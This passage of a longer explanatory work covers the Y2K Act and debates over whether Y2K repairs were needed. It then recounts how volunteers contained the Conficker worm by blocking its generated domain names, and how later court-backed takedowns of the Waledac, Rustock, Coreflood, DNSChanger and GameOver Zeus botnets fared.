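Congress went further in the *Y2K Act* (1999), which limited what companies could lose in court over the failures themselves. Outside contract cases, each defendant would normally pay only for its own share of the fault. Punitive damages against firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees could not exceed $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was less. A plaintiff also had to wait 30 days before suing, and 60 more if the defendant agreed to try to fix the problem, according to FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress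 Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*. The act did not apply to claims for death or injury. It became law on 20 July 1999, so it could have affected only the last five months of the work.

International coordination started later still. In December 1998 the United Nations called together delegates from about 120 countries, and Koskinen later told Congress that probably half "weren't sure why they were there". The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 with money from the World Bank. It sent bulletins to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days and passed on repair methods that had worked. It was never officially part of the UN or the World Bank, which spared it some delay. In June more than 170 countries sent delegates to a second meeting, and the Senate committee reported that nearly all of them were by then making a serious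 effort.

### What failed

Hundreds of systems failed on and after 1 January 2000, and nearly all the failures were small. The most serious in the United States was probably at a ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites. It failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, and the Defense Department used backup procedures until 3 January. Wind-shear alarms at eight Federal Aviation Administration sites stopped for up to two hours and twelve minutes. A software fault at a bank delayed at least $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down.

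More than 7,000 small merchants charged customers twice. They all used the same card-processing software and had not installed an upgrade that its maker said it had announced in February 1999. By 6 January 2000 the card companies had counted more than 470,000 duplicate transactions. They pressed the merchants to upgrade by refusing to settle their payments until they did, and by 19 January more than 5,800 had upgraded, according to Willemssen.

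The Senate committee listed failures in dozens of foreign countries, though it could not verify each case or confirm that the date had caused it. In Italy, the court system in Bari erased its 1999 data. In Russia's far east, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating. Surveys suggested that about 5 per cent of private firms in Britain had computer failures.

The count is certainly too low. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told the International Y2K Cooperation Center that they had seen no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, attributed some of this underreporting to embarrassment. In surveys taken before the new year, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already had a Year 2000 glitch, and the public had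 noticed almost none of these glitches.

### Was the disaster prevented or exaggerated?

The economist John Quiggin predicted in 1999 that little would go wrong. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the money spent specifically on the problem was wasted. He would have repaired the few systems that must never stop and left the rest until they failed, an approach known as "fix on failure". His main evidence is that places that did little to prepare also had little trouble.

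Some of the warnings were wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. Even faulty embedded systems usually kept running and only logged a wrong date. Spending on testing produced the information that corrected the forecast, but much of that information came too late to avoid the cost of checking devices that had never needed it.

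Quiggin's favourite example is Italy. Its official Year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and repairs were largely confined to critical systems. British and American advisers warned travellers to stay away, but little went wrong. Italy's experience refutes the prediction that poorly prepared rich countries would suffer chaos, but it does not show that repairs were unnecessary, because Italy repaired its most important systems and used software and equipment that others had already repaired. Multinational companies fixed their plants and offices wherever they were. The Senate committee admitted that it had known little about other countries' preparations and had probably underestimated the work they did in the last two months of 1999.

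Countries that started late also paid less for the same repair, because they could use the automated tools and knew from others' tests of power plants and telephone systems which few embedded devices needed attention. Quiggin replies that if starting late worked for Italy, Australia should have done the same. That is a fair point for any single country, but it would not have worked for all of them together, because somebody had to develop the tools and do the first tests. Those who depended most on computers had good reason not to wait.

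The Cooperation Center tried to show that differences in spending were smaller than critics supposed by adjusting each country's spending for its number of automated systems. The resulting index still ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, and neither late starts nor hidden costs have been shown to explain all of the difference. Sweden's position at the top is also evidence against Quiggin's description of the panic as confined to English-speaking countries, and some analysts thought that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per head as the United States.

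Quiggin's argument is stronger for small businesses. Many had done nothing, and officials expected widespread failures among them. When few appeared, the President's Council explained that firms fix small problems quickly and don't report them. Quiggin observes that this amounts to saying that fix on failure worked. The merchants with the unrepaired card software come closest to an experiment. Their systems did fail, so the defect was real, and most had repaired them within two weeks. Meanwhile, customers were charged twice, and the card companies had to reverse the charges. A delay of that length was tolerable in a shop but might not have been in a hospital.

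Those who did the repairs point to the faults they found in testing. In an exchange with Quiggin in *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the event, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems recalled finding faults that would have affected firms testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Samples perish and some tests are urgent, so a stoppage there could not wait for a later fix. Such evidence shows that a fault existed, and sometimes that it was serious, but not how much damage it would have done, since that depends on how soon somebody would have noticed and repaired it. In the same exchange, Quiggin accepted that repair had been a success in large organisations whose critical systems depended on correct dates. He had served on the board of a government body that had no such systems and was advised to check even its microwave ovens.

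The two sides therefore disagree mainly about the less critical systems, and about why organisations spent so much on them. Quiggin attributes the spending to managers' fear of blame. A manager who skipped the repairs would have saved some money if all went well but been blamed if anything broke, while one who overspent could credit the quiet New Year to the repairs. He thinks that fear of lawsuits, strongest in the United States, made this worse. Congress, however, found that this fear was also keeping technically skilled people away from repair projects. Both can be true, since owners could be sued for doing nothing and contractors for helping. But Sweden's spending suggests that lawsuits were not the whole explanation.

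No government carried out a proper evaluation, which might have settled more of this. Australia, which spent A$12 billion by official estimates, published a 17-page report that did not compare costs and benefits, and the American council's final report did little more to compare them. The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center both judged the effort a success, but they had taken part in it. The best evidence would have been a record of the faults that companies found before 2000 and what each fault would have done if left unfixed. Companies had that information but no reason to publish it once the date had passed.

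## How did volunteers contain the Conficker worm, and why did they fail to remove it?

Volunteers contained Conficker by registering or blocking, in advance, the domain names that its author could have used to send it new code. They failed to remove it because it was on millions of computers that they did not own and could not legally enter. They faced a new deadline every day, whereas the people who repaired systems for the year 2000 had worked towards a single date that they knew years ahead. The volunteers also started with a method that had just failed for lack of money.

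### Srizbi and the price of domain names

In November 2008 internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company that critics accused of sheltering criminals. McColo had hosted the command servers of Srizbi, a botnet of about 500,000 computers that sent an estimated 40 per cent of the world's spam, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection* (2008). Srizbi's creators had prepared a backup command channel in case they lost those servers, using a list of generated domain names. Krebs (2009) reported in *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm* that the list contained four names and was replaced every 72 hours.

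FireEye, a Californian security firm, worked out the algorithm and began buying the names before the criminals could, a tactic known as defensive registration. In *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming* (Keizer, 2008), FireEye's Fengmin Gong said the firm had bought a couple of hundred. Four names every three days is only about twenty in two weeks, so FireEye was probably covering several versions of the malware. It stopped on 24 November because it could not afford to continue. The next day somebody else registered the new batch, and Srizbi's machines connected to servers in Estonia.

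The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), the study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, counts this as a failure in which the criminals regained control. But The Register reported that some 100,000 machines could reach the Estonian servers for only about 13 hours before the servers went offline, long enough for a test run of Russian-language spam. Sophos, a security firm, found that Srizbi had still not recovered months later, and eWeek credited an update to Microsoft's free removal tool with eliminating it.

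Gong had seen defensive registration as "just a way to buy us time" to reach the owners of infected machines. The people who later fought Conficker learned from the episode that the method worked but that one company could not pay for it.

### How the worm chose its names

Microsoft patched the flaw that Conficker exploited on 23 October 2008, outside its monthly update schedule, because attackers already had an exploit. Conficker appeared 29 days later, on 21 November. Researchers at SRI were monitoring a block of internet addresses for attacks, and on 20 November they saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour, little more than the usual background. By nine the next morning they were seeing 115,000 an hour. In January the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

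A second variant, Conficker B, followed on 29 December. It also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept it out. It disabled popular antivirus programs on the machines it infected.

Both variants generated their domain names from the date, as many botnets do. Leder and Werner (2009) found in *Know Your Enemy* that an infected machine took the date from a well-known website, such as Google or Yahoo, so every machine running the same variant produced the same 250 names that day. Whoever wrote the worm, possibly several people, needed to register only one of those names to reach the machines.

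Defenders who owned one of Conficker's domain names could not use a sinkhole to send infected machines a program that would remove the worm. Conficker accepted a download only if it carried a valid digital signature, and only the worm's author had the key to make one. Leder and Werner thought the signature scheme too strong to attack.

The author soon reacted to the defenders. On 16 February 2009, four days after they announced themselves, a revised B appeared that could receive new code without contacting a domain. Conficker C followed in early March. (Some accounts date C to late February, probably because Microsoft used that letter for the revised B.)

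| Variant | First seen | Names generated each day | Domain endings | Names each machine tried | Machines that one unblocked name could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | 250 | all running A |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | 250 | all running B |
| C | early March 2009 | 50,000 | 110 or 116 | 500, at random | about 1 per cent of those running C |

### What one missed name was worth

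Under variants A and B, the defenders had few names to deal with, but they had to catch every one. Suppose they missed one name in 10,000. One variant generated 7,500 names in a 30-day month, so the chance of catching them all would be 0.9999^7,500, or about 47 per cent. The worm's author would have to notice a missed name on the right day, but could then reach every machine running that variant.

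Conficker C reversed this by having each machine pick 500 of the day's 50,000 domain names at random, giving it a 1 per cent chance of trying any particular name. In a botnet of a million machines, about 10,000 would try a given unblocked name. The true figure was slightly lower, because a machine paused for 40 to 50 seconds between attempts, took about six hours to get through its 500 names, and then slept for 24 hours before starting again.

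The worm's author could still have reached many machines by waiting. If defenders missed one name every day, the share of machines reached after *d* days would be 1 − 0.99^*d*, which comes to 26 per cent after a month and half after 69 days. Symantec also published a simulation in which registering a few domains a day could yield worthwhile results in time.

If the defenders had blocked 99 per cent of the names, 500 would have remained open each day. An author willing to pay for all 500 could have reached almost every machine in a day, because the chance that a given machine would miss every one was 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent. Blocking C's names therefore raised the author's costs, but only near-perfect coverage could have kept the author from reaching the machines.

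C also had a peer-to-peer channel, which made the domain names less important. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*, found that C machines scanned the internet for one another and could pass new code directly into the running worm. Once a few machines had a program signed by the worm's author, they could pass it to the others, and no registry could stop them. Some members of the group thought the 50,000 names were a "red herring", meant to exhaust the defenders. Many members thought it was more important to block the older variants' 250 names a day, because those variants had infected several times as many machines and relied much more on domain names.

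### From private purchases to a working group

At first nobody coordinated the response. Researchers and antivirus firms separately bought domains that Conficker used, mostly to count infections. Krebs reported that one researcher registered some under the names of Microsoft and the FBI while the FBI was investigating people who had recently registered such domains.

The largest buyer was Support Intelligence, a San Francisco security firm run by Rick Wesson. It was registering 500 domain names a day at its own expense, as many as variants A and B generated together. According to ICANN's own account, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the firm asked ICANN for help with the cost on 28 January 2009. Symantec, Kaspersky and others contributed money, but those involved could see that the arrangement would not last.

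On the same day, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets, set up a mailing list for people working on Conficker, nearly all of whom knew each other. Around then, T.J. Campana of Microsoft asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz, to have the worm's domain names blocked there. Joffe asked ICANN to waive its fee for each registration. ICANN had never received such a request, but it agreed.

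The contracts that the .com, .net and .org registries had with ICANN also did not allow them to set names aside on their own initiative, not even gibberish ones. Most of the people who could solve this happened to be in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February for a conference on the security of the domain name system. They included ICANN's senior managers and its chief lawyer, an FBI agent, researchers, and the three companies that ran all five of the domain endings used by Conficker A. They agreed that researchers would generate the lists of names and registries would block them. ICANN would arrange exceptions to the contracts, at first until 1 April, and approach the country registries.

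Conficker B also used domain names ending in .cn, China's country code. The Americans expected difficulty getting these names blocked and put a good deal of work into the request. The Chinese registry, which has close ties to the government, agreed soon after a public holiday and blocked the names. Some analysts thought it also seized names that already had owners without first checking who they were. China ran its own sinkhole, and the two sides disagreed over how much data each would share.

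The group chose Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta, to store the sinkhole data for the other endings. A security company could use a list of infected computers to find customers, and a criminal could use it to find victims. Competing firms were more willing to give their data to a university, and some set conditions on how others could use it.

On 12 February, 83 days after the worm appeared, Microsoft announced the partnership and a reward of $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction. By then the group had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days.

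### A hundred registries in three weeks

Conficker C was due to start using its 50,000 domain names on 1 April. Once researchers had analysed it, the group had less than three weeks to win over the registries of more than 100 countries. ICANN had never tried to reach all of them in an emergency, and some of its contact details were wrong or led to people without authority to act. Its staff sent each registry a briefing and a list of the names to block under its ending. Some companies ran several endings, which helped. Afilias, which ran .info, also managed about a dozen country endings, including India's.

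ICANN could only ask registries to cooperate. Some wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of making threats. Piscitello points out that even a day's wait for a court can be too long when the list of domain names changes daily.

The registries also had to avoid blocking innocent websites. C's names were only four to nine letters long, compared with eight to eleven for the earlier variants, and Leder and Werner calculated that 150 to 200 of them a day would match names that somebody already owned. Members of the group investigated each match. If they could not verify that a site was legitimate, the registry or registrar took it down. They made a few mistakes, which they corrected quickly. Even if nobody blocked a matching name, its owner could be harmed, since millions of infected machines might try to contact the site at once. One of the names the worm was due to contact on 13 March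 belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes.

By late March the mailing list had at least 300 members, too many for making decisions, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it. In mid-March the group had split into subgroups for malware analysis, domain registration, sinkhole data, remediation and public relations, with a core of about a dozen people making the main decisions. The smaller lists let members check newcomers again and talk more freely, but the split also left many people, including some of the leaders, without a view of the whole effort.

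Nobody could give orders in these subgroups, so Campana, and later Joffe, led by seeking agreement. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one member told The Rendon Group, explaining that people would have quit. Relying on personal acquaintance also kept out some people who could have helped. One researcher who joined more than a month after the start said nobody had invited him or his colleagues.

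Nothing happened on 1 April. The press had expected a catastrophe, but the working group had not, because Conficker C was only due to begin looking for updates that day. The Rendon Group writes that the working group had blocked all of the domain names, but it also says that a few registries refused because of domestic rules, and Piscitello remarked that full participation was doubtful. The working group probably blocked nearly all of the names.

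### The March slips and Conficker E

The group had already made its most serious mistakes by then. On 10 and 17 March it failed to register domain names that machines infected with Conficker B were due to contact, which let the worm's author upgrade some of those machines to C. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one part of its study and three in another, and blames human error, including mistakes in generating the lists of names. On 19 March one member wrote to the others that they had lost the battle to keep A and B from turning into C.

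The slips cannot explain every upgrade, because some machines had already been upgraded to Conficker C by 5 March. SRI International reports that the group learned of the new variant when it reached a machine that a member had deliberately infected with Conficker B. It is unclear how the first copies travelled, because no record of the network traffic was available.

Nearly a million machines upgraded to Conficker C, according to The Rendon Group. Symantec estimated that around 3 million machines were infected with Conficker B when the upgrades began, and guessed that only a small fraction had converted. By either account, most did not upgrade, although one unblocked domain name could in principle have reached them all. One possible reason is that millions of machines contacting the same domain can overwhelm its server, a danger that Leder and Werner mention.

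The author then used C once. On 7 April, machines infected with C began to receive Conficker E through the peer-to-peer channel. E installed a spam program and another that frightened users into paying for fake antivirus software. On 3 May, E deleted itself and left C in place. It looked to some members as though the author had rented the botnet to other criminals for a month.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50 to $100 each, and that police in several countries arrested people linked to the $72 million business in 2011. The sellers must have reached most of those customers by means other than Conficker. The sinkholes recorded only about a million internet addresses of computers infected with Conficker C in April 2009, so nearly every victim would have had to pay to account for all the sales.

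### Did the blocking work, or did the author give up?

The Rendon Group's study of the response drew on interviews with 15 people who had worked on it. All but one called the effort a success, or a qualified success, at slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. They were judging their own work, and they had also reviewed a draft of the study. The study concludes more cautiously that the volunteers probably made things harder for the worm's author, but that the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest".

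That doubt is well founded, because members admitted that a truly determined author would have found and exploited an error in their lists. The group also couldn't stop the author from sending anything to machines infected with the C variant, yet the author used this access only for a month of spam and fraud. Nobody saw another variant after that. Some interviewees thought the publicity had scared the author off, and others thought the whole botnet was a test or a diversion.

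But in February and March the author was clearly trying. The revised B appeared within days of the group's announcement, and C was largely a response to the blocking. The best evidence that the blocking mattered comes from the group's slips in March, when it left names open and an update got through to machines that had been out of reach. This suggests that the author would have upgraded many more A and B machines if the names had all been available.

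How much credit the volunteers deserve therefore depends on the variant. Blocking kept the worm's author from reaching most machines infected with variants A and B during the months when he or she wanted them. It did not protect machines infected with variant C, whose owners avoided worse harm because the author chose not to cause it. No one can tell how much the blocking achieved after April 2009, since there is no sign that the author tried to reach the A and B machines again.

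### Why the machines stayed infected

When The Rendon Group interviewed members of the Conficker Working Group, at least five million computers still had the worm. Members called the effort to remove it an "absolute failure" and a "complete failure". One thought the working group should never have attempted it.

The group spent February and March on the daily lists and took up remediation as a common task only after 1 April. In February, some members had believed that they needed only to hold the worm back until Microsoft and the antivirus firms got their tools to customers. On 11 January, Microsoft had released a tool that removed the early variants, and other firms had their own. The owners who most needed these tools were often the ones who did not update their computers. Many had pirated copies of Windows. Microsoft offered security updates for pirated copies too, but some owners avoided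 them or lacked an earlier update that the patch required.

The worm was also hard to remove. Variant C blocked the websites of Microsoft and the antivirus firms, deleted the restore points users needed to return a machine to an earlier state, and checked every second for security programs to shut down. Companies cleaned their networks, then reinfected them when an employee plugged in an infected USB drive. Hospitals had the same trouble with medical equipment.

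Internet providers could have told customers that their computers were infected, but the group's members contacted providers through people they happened to know. One interviewee said that a security firm can earn money by cleaning up the computers of one provider's customers, but nobody pays for cleaning up the whole internet. One of the more successful ideas was an "eye chart", a web page that showed people at a glance whether they had the worm. Two large South Korean websites used a version of it.

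The defenders might have tried to repair the infected machines themselves. Conficker's signature scheme did not entirely rule this out, because Leder and Werner had found weaknesses in the worm that would have allowed others to exploit it. They left these out of their public paper at the group's request. The law was another obstacle. In October 2009, Joffe complained in a Canadian newspaper that a ban on running programs on a computer without its owner's permission, meant for criminals, also stopped scientists from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine. He had a point about the rule's drawbacks, but a program that changes millions of strangers' computers can also break some of them, and no one had authorized the group to take that risk.

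### Fatigue and a one-way street

Members most often said, when asked what they would have told themselves a year earlier, that they should have prepared for a longer effort. Many had full-time jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. Nobody started one task involving the worm's encryption because it would have taken at least six months and they did not expect the group to last that long. Several thought two to five paid staff could have kept track of the lists while volunteers did the rest.

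The registries grew tired too. An Afilias spokeswoman told InternetNews in *Conficker* that her registry alone had blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year. ICANN had waived its fees, but the registries bore the cost of the work. Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue to the end of 2009. Some then said they would no longer block variant C's names, though every registry needed for variants A and B stayed. Other threats went unattended. One member thought Zeus, a malicious program that criminals used to make money, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

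The group gave the US government a good deal of information and got little back. Members had personal contacts in the FBI, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and law enforcement staff from several countries read the mailing lists. The government's incident response team, US-CERT, joined the list only in mid-March, about six weeks after it began. Most of those who discussed this with The Rendon Group said that information went only to the government, although a few received some through friends.

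Some members discovered that classified government briefings had repeated their research word for word without naming them. This was discourteous, and it was also dangerous because an analyst who saw the same finding in a group email and a government briefing might take the second as independent confirmation of the first, when both came from the same hurried work. Government money did help in one respect, by funding SRI's research, which the group used to understand the worm.

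### Six years of cleaning up

Asghari and colleagues at Delft University of Technology later used the group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare what happened to infected machines in 62 countries. Because the worm's author had abandoned the botnet, changes in its size after the early months mostly reflected the worm's spread and owners' efforts to remove it.

A sinkhole records internet addresses rather than computers, so the researchers had to correct for the difference. Some German providers gave each customer a new address every day, so a weekly count would have included the same machine several times. Dutch customers often kept the same address for months. The researchers therefore used the average number of addresses seen in an hour, which misses machines that are off but makes countries easier to compare. They divided this average by the number of broadband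 subscribers and removed sudden drops caused by faults in the sinkhole.

Infections did not peak until about the end of 2010, almost two years after the group formed. Cutting off the author did not stop A and B, which needed no orders to spread. After the peak, numbers in each country fell by a roughly constant proportion, following the curve

bots(*t*) = *H* · e^(−γ(*t* − *t*ₚ)),

where *H* is the height of the peak, *t*ₚ the week in which it occurred and γ the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009. Over 52 weeks that gives a fall of 1 − e^(−0.468), or 37 per cent a year, so the typical country needed about a year and a half to halve its infections. The slowest managed about 23 per cent a year and the fastest more than 50. Six years after the worm appeared, nearly a million machines still had it.

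By 2011 several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national anti-botnet centres or similar schemes, which passed lists of infected addresses to internet providers and helped customers clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on the growth, peak or decline of Conficker. A test comparing the rate of decline in countries with and without such schemes gave a *p*-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. Because only about half a dozen countries had schemes, the test is strong evidence only against a large benefit and could easily have missed a modest one.

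The providers may have decided that a botnet without an operator did not justify the expense of contacting customers. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes told the researchers that they had passed on the Conficker data, so any failure came after that. Two North American providers who did contact their customers said that some ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected.

Ignoring a dead botnet carried a risk, however. The researchers compared six weeks of their logs from the end of 2014 with those of GameOver Zeus, a later and more dangerous botnet. About 15 per cent of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker logs. Because address changes could have inflated that figure, the researchers also compared the logs day by day and found a 6 per cent overlap, still far more than expected by chance.

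How widely people in a country used pirated software and how developed its computing and communications were predicted the height of its peak much better than any clean-up scheme. Together these two factors accounted for 78 per cent of the variation between countries, after allowing for how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy. In many countries Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so the owners of infected machines were slower than average to replace their systems. Finland, where the national response team, the telecoms regulator and the main providers had been notifying customers since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. The study could not separate the effect of that work from the advantages that Finland shared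 with other rich countries.

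## Why do some botnet takedowns last while others fail within weeks?

A takedown lasts when defenders find every command channel, seize them all at once and keep them, and when the operators cannot quickly infect new machines. The Conficker volunteers had to persuade registries to help. From 2010, companies and police sought court orders that registries and hosting firms had to obey, and sometimes permission to send commands to the infected machines. TrickBot's operators were installing it on new machines within two days of Microsoft announcing the takedown in 2020, but those behind GameOver Zeus never regained the network they lost in 2014.

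### What the defenders have to seize

In the simplest botnets, every infected machine contacts a server whose address or domain name is written into the malware. Seizing that server cuts off the operator's control, so operators usually rent many servers from different companies. An infected machine needs to reach only one of them to receive commands.

If a botnet generates its domain names, as Srizbi and Conficker did, defenders have to keep blocking them for as long as machines stay infected. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central server to seize, so defenders have to work out how the infected machines choose their contacts, then feed them false addresses until each machine reaches only the defenders' computers.

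Many operators combine these designs. GameOver Zeus machines normally used the peer-to-peer network but turned to generated domain names if no other infected machine answered, according to the security firm Dell SecureWorks. Defenders need to seize all the channels together, because an operator who still holds one can use it to send every machine new addresses. Defenders can also lose a channel they have seized. In 2009 a working group took the domain names of Mariposa, a botnet of about 600,000 machines, but the botnet's operators bribed a registrar to return them, according to *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013).

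### Waledac: a lawsuit against unknown people

Microsoft used a civil suit to keep control of a botnet's domain names. In February 2010 it sued 27 unnamed "John Does" over Waledac, a botnet that Microsoft thought could send 1.5 billion spam messages a day. It filed in a federal court in Virginia, the home state of Verisign, which runs .com. Microsoft asked for a temporary restraining order *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears only one side, because the usual notice to defendants would have given Waledac's operators time to move.

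On 22 February the judge ordered the disconnection of 277 domain names, and the registry complied. Microsoft and outside researchers then disrupted the botnet's peer-to-peer channel. Three days into the operation, Microsoft's *Cracking Down on Botnets* (Cranton, 2010) reported that the company had cut off the vast majority of infected machines but had cleaned none of them.

The operators could still have contested the order in court. Instead, according to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they tried to overwhelm the website of Microsoft's law firm with traffic and threatened one of the researchers. Microsoft presented this as evidence that they knew about the case. The court entered a default judgment, and on 27 October it permanently transferred 276 of the domain names to Microsoft, so nobody had to keep renewing a temporary order.

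Cutting the command channel did more against Waledac than against Conficker because it also stopped Waledac from growing. Microsoft first estimated that Waledac had infected hundreds of thousands of computers, but it saw only 70,000 to 80,000 infected addresses at the time of the takedown and about 22,000 by March 2011. Microsoft attributed the decline to clean-up work and "natural decay", and reported no new infections after the domain names were cut off. Conficker could spread without orders, and it kept growing for almost two years after its author lost most of the domain names.

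### Rustock: raids on hosting companies

Rustock infected about a million computers and at times sent 30 billion spam messages a day. The infected computers contacted numerical IP addresses written into the malware, so a court order over domain names would not have cut off the main channel for controlling them. Microsoft needed to seize more than 100 servers, but the legal theory it had used against Waledac gave it no right to seize physical property.

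Richard Boscovich, the Microsoft lawyer in charge of the Rustock takedown, relied on the Lanham Act, the American trademark law, for the right to seize the botnet's servers without warning. Companies had long used the law to seize fake handbags and pirated DVDs this way, with a court hearing a few days later. Rustock's spam advertised fake Viagra and fake Microsoft lotteries. Investigators from Pfizer, which makes Viagra, bought the pills through the spam's links, and Pfizer gave evidence to the court. Boscovich argued that the servers' hard drives could be seized because they would hold spam templates with both companies' trademarks on them. He explained his reasoning to Krebs on Security (2011), a journalist's blog about cybercrime.

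On 16 March 2011 US marshals, forensic experts and Microsoft staff entered the premises of five hosting companies in seven cities to take down the Rustock botnet. The companies' internet providers cut off the botnet's IP addresses. Dutch police helped dismantle the part of its command structure outside the United States, and China's incident response team blocked domain names there that Rustock might have used later, according to Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011). A US court also gave Microsoft control of more than 1,500 fallback domain names. Microsoft bought others that were still unregistered, then asked registries to block more because buying them was expensive.

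Rustock's spam fell to almost nothing at 14:45 GMT that day. eWeek's *Rustock Botnet Size Nearly Halved Since Server Takedown* reports that months later the number of infected machines had nearly halved and the botnet was still silent. It helped a good deal that only two of the control servers were outside the United States, so one American court could reach nearly all of them. The servers had also been easy to find for a long time, as they had run for an average of 251 days.

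### Coreflood: telling the malware to stop

A spam botnet does little harm once it stops receiving commands, but malware that steals passwords may keep collecting them. Coreflood, which criminals had used for nearly a decade, recorded what people typed, including their banking details. In April 2011 the FBI seized its five control servers and 29 domain names. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*, the malware would have kept running and collecting data if no server answered it. Prosecutors therefore obtained a court order that let the government run substitute servers and reply to infected machines in the United States with a command to stop the malware.

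No American court had allowed this before, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011). It was technically possible because Coreflood was old and did not check who had sent a command. Conficker required a signature from its author, so it would have rejected the command.

The stop command worked only until the computer was restarted, so the server had to resend it each time. According to the U.S. Government's *Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011), the number of signals that infected machines sent each day fell by nearly 90 per cent in the United States over the first ten days. It fell by more than 75 per cent abroad, where the government sent no stop command, so most of the decline probably had another cause. The government's main explanation was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus firms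 time to write software that recognised it. The government was arguing for an extension of the order, and its measure was rough, since a machine restarted twice counted twice. The series also ended on Good Friday, when many office computers would have been off, so both declines may be overstated.

The order helped at least one victim. After a warning from the FBI, a hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Because the malware was no longer running, staff could repair the machines without first having to stop the theft of data. The government let owners opt out of the stop command, and it planned to uninstall Coreflood only for those who consented in writing.

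### DNSChanger: eight months of life support

The DNSChanger malware altered computers' settings so that they looked up domain names on servers run by criminals. The criminals could then send people to the wrong sites and replace the advertisements they saw. In November 2011 prosecutors announced charges against a ring of seven people. The FBI wanted the servers as evidence, but about half a million computers depended on them and might have lost internet access without them.

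A court allowed the Internet Systems Consortium, a small non-profit, to run two replacement servers. Its founder, Paul Vixie, installed them in New York on the night of the raid and moved victims over in groups while the rest of the team worked on other continents. In CircleID's *DNS Changer* (2012), Vixie writes that no private company could legally have offered this service on the open internet without a judge's permission.

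The order gave a new working group about four months to find the victims and help them clean their machines. Many victims would have had to reinstall Windows or repair the settings of a home router, and most people can't or won't do either. In March 2012 hundreds of thousands of computers still used the replacement servers, and the judge granted four more months. In late June more than 300,000 systems were still infected, and 12 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had at least one of them, according to Krebs on Security (2012).

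The consortium shut the servers down on 9 July. AT&T, Verizon and other providers then ran replacements for their own customers (InternetNews, *U.S. Internet Providers Continuing to Deliver DNS Changer DNS Services*, 2012). Vixie had opposed any permanent service of this kind, and wrote that society is "much better at strategies for coping than we are at strategies for remediation". Several readers replied that the replacement servers were part of the problem, because people whose internet connection works see no reason to repair anything. These readers would have given a short warning and then switched the servers off. That might have cleaned more machines, but also disconnected people who had never understood the warning.

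### GameOver Zeus: a peer-to-peer network

GameOver Zeus, malware that stole banking passwords, infected between 500,000 and a million computers, and the FBI blamed it for more than $100 million in losses. Its operators could send commands through any infected machine, so defenders had to take over its peer-to-peer network and its fallback domain names at the same time.

They did so on Friday 30 May 2014, three days before the public announcement, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, which supplied servers for the operation. A court in Pittsburgh had authorised the government to redirect infected machines to substitute servers and to pass their addresses to response teams and companies that could help the victims. Police from more than ten countries took part. The security firms Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike did much of the technical work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's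 *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The department also lists Microsoft, Symantec, Shadowserver and the registry companies Afilias and Neustar among the other helpers, all of which had worked on Conficker five years earlier.

The Justice Department reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that by July all or nearly all of the active machines were contacting only the government's server, and that the number of infected machines had fallen by 31 per cent. On 10 July criminals began emailing a new version of the malware, which had no peer-to-peer channel and generated 1,000 domain names a day. Dell SecureWorks registered one of those names and saw 177 infected machines contact it in twelve hours. Each machine works through a list of names, so a single name may attract only some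 of them, but the new botnet was clearly starting again from almost nothing.

Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with running the network. He was still at large the following year, so the takedown succeeded without his arrest.

### TrickBot and Emotet restored each other

TrickBot began as a banking trojan and was later used as a service for delivering ransomware, malware that locks files until the victim pays. By 2020 it had infected more than a million computers (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*). Officials feared that criminals would use it to disrupt the American election that November.

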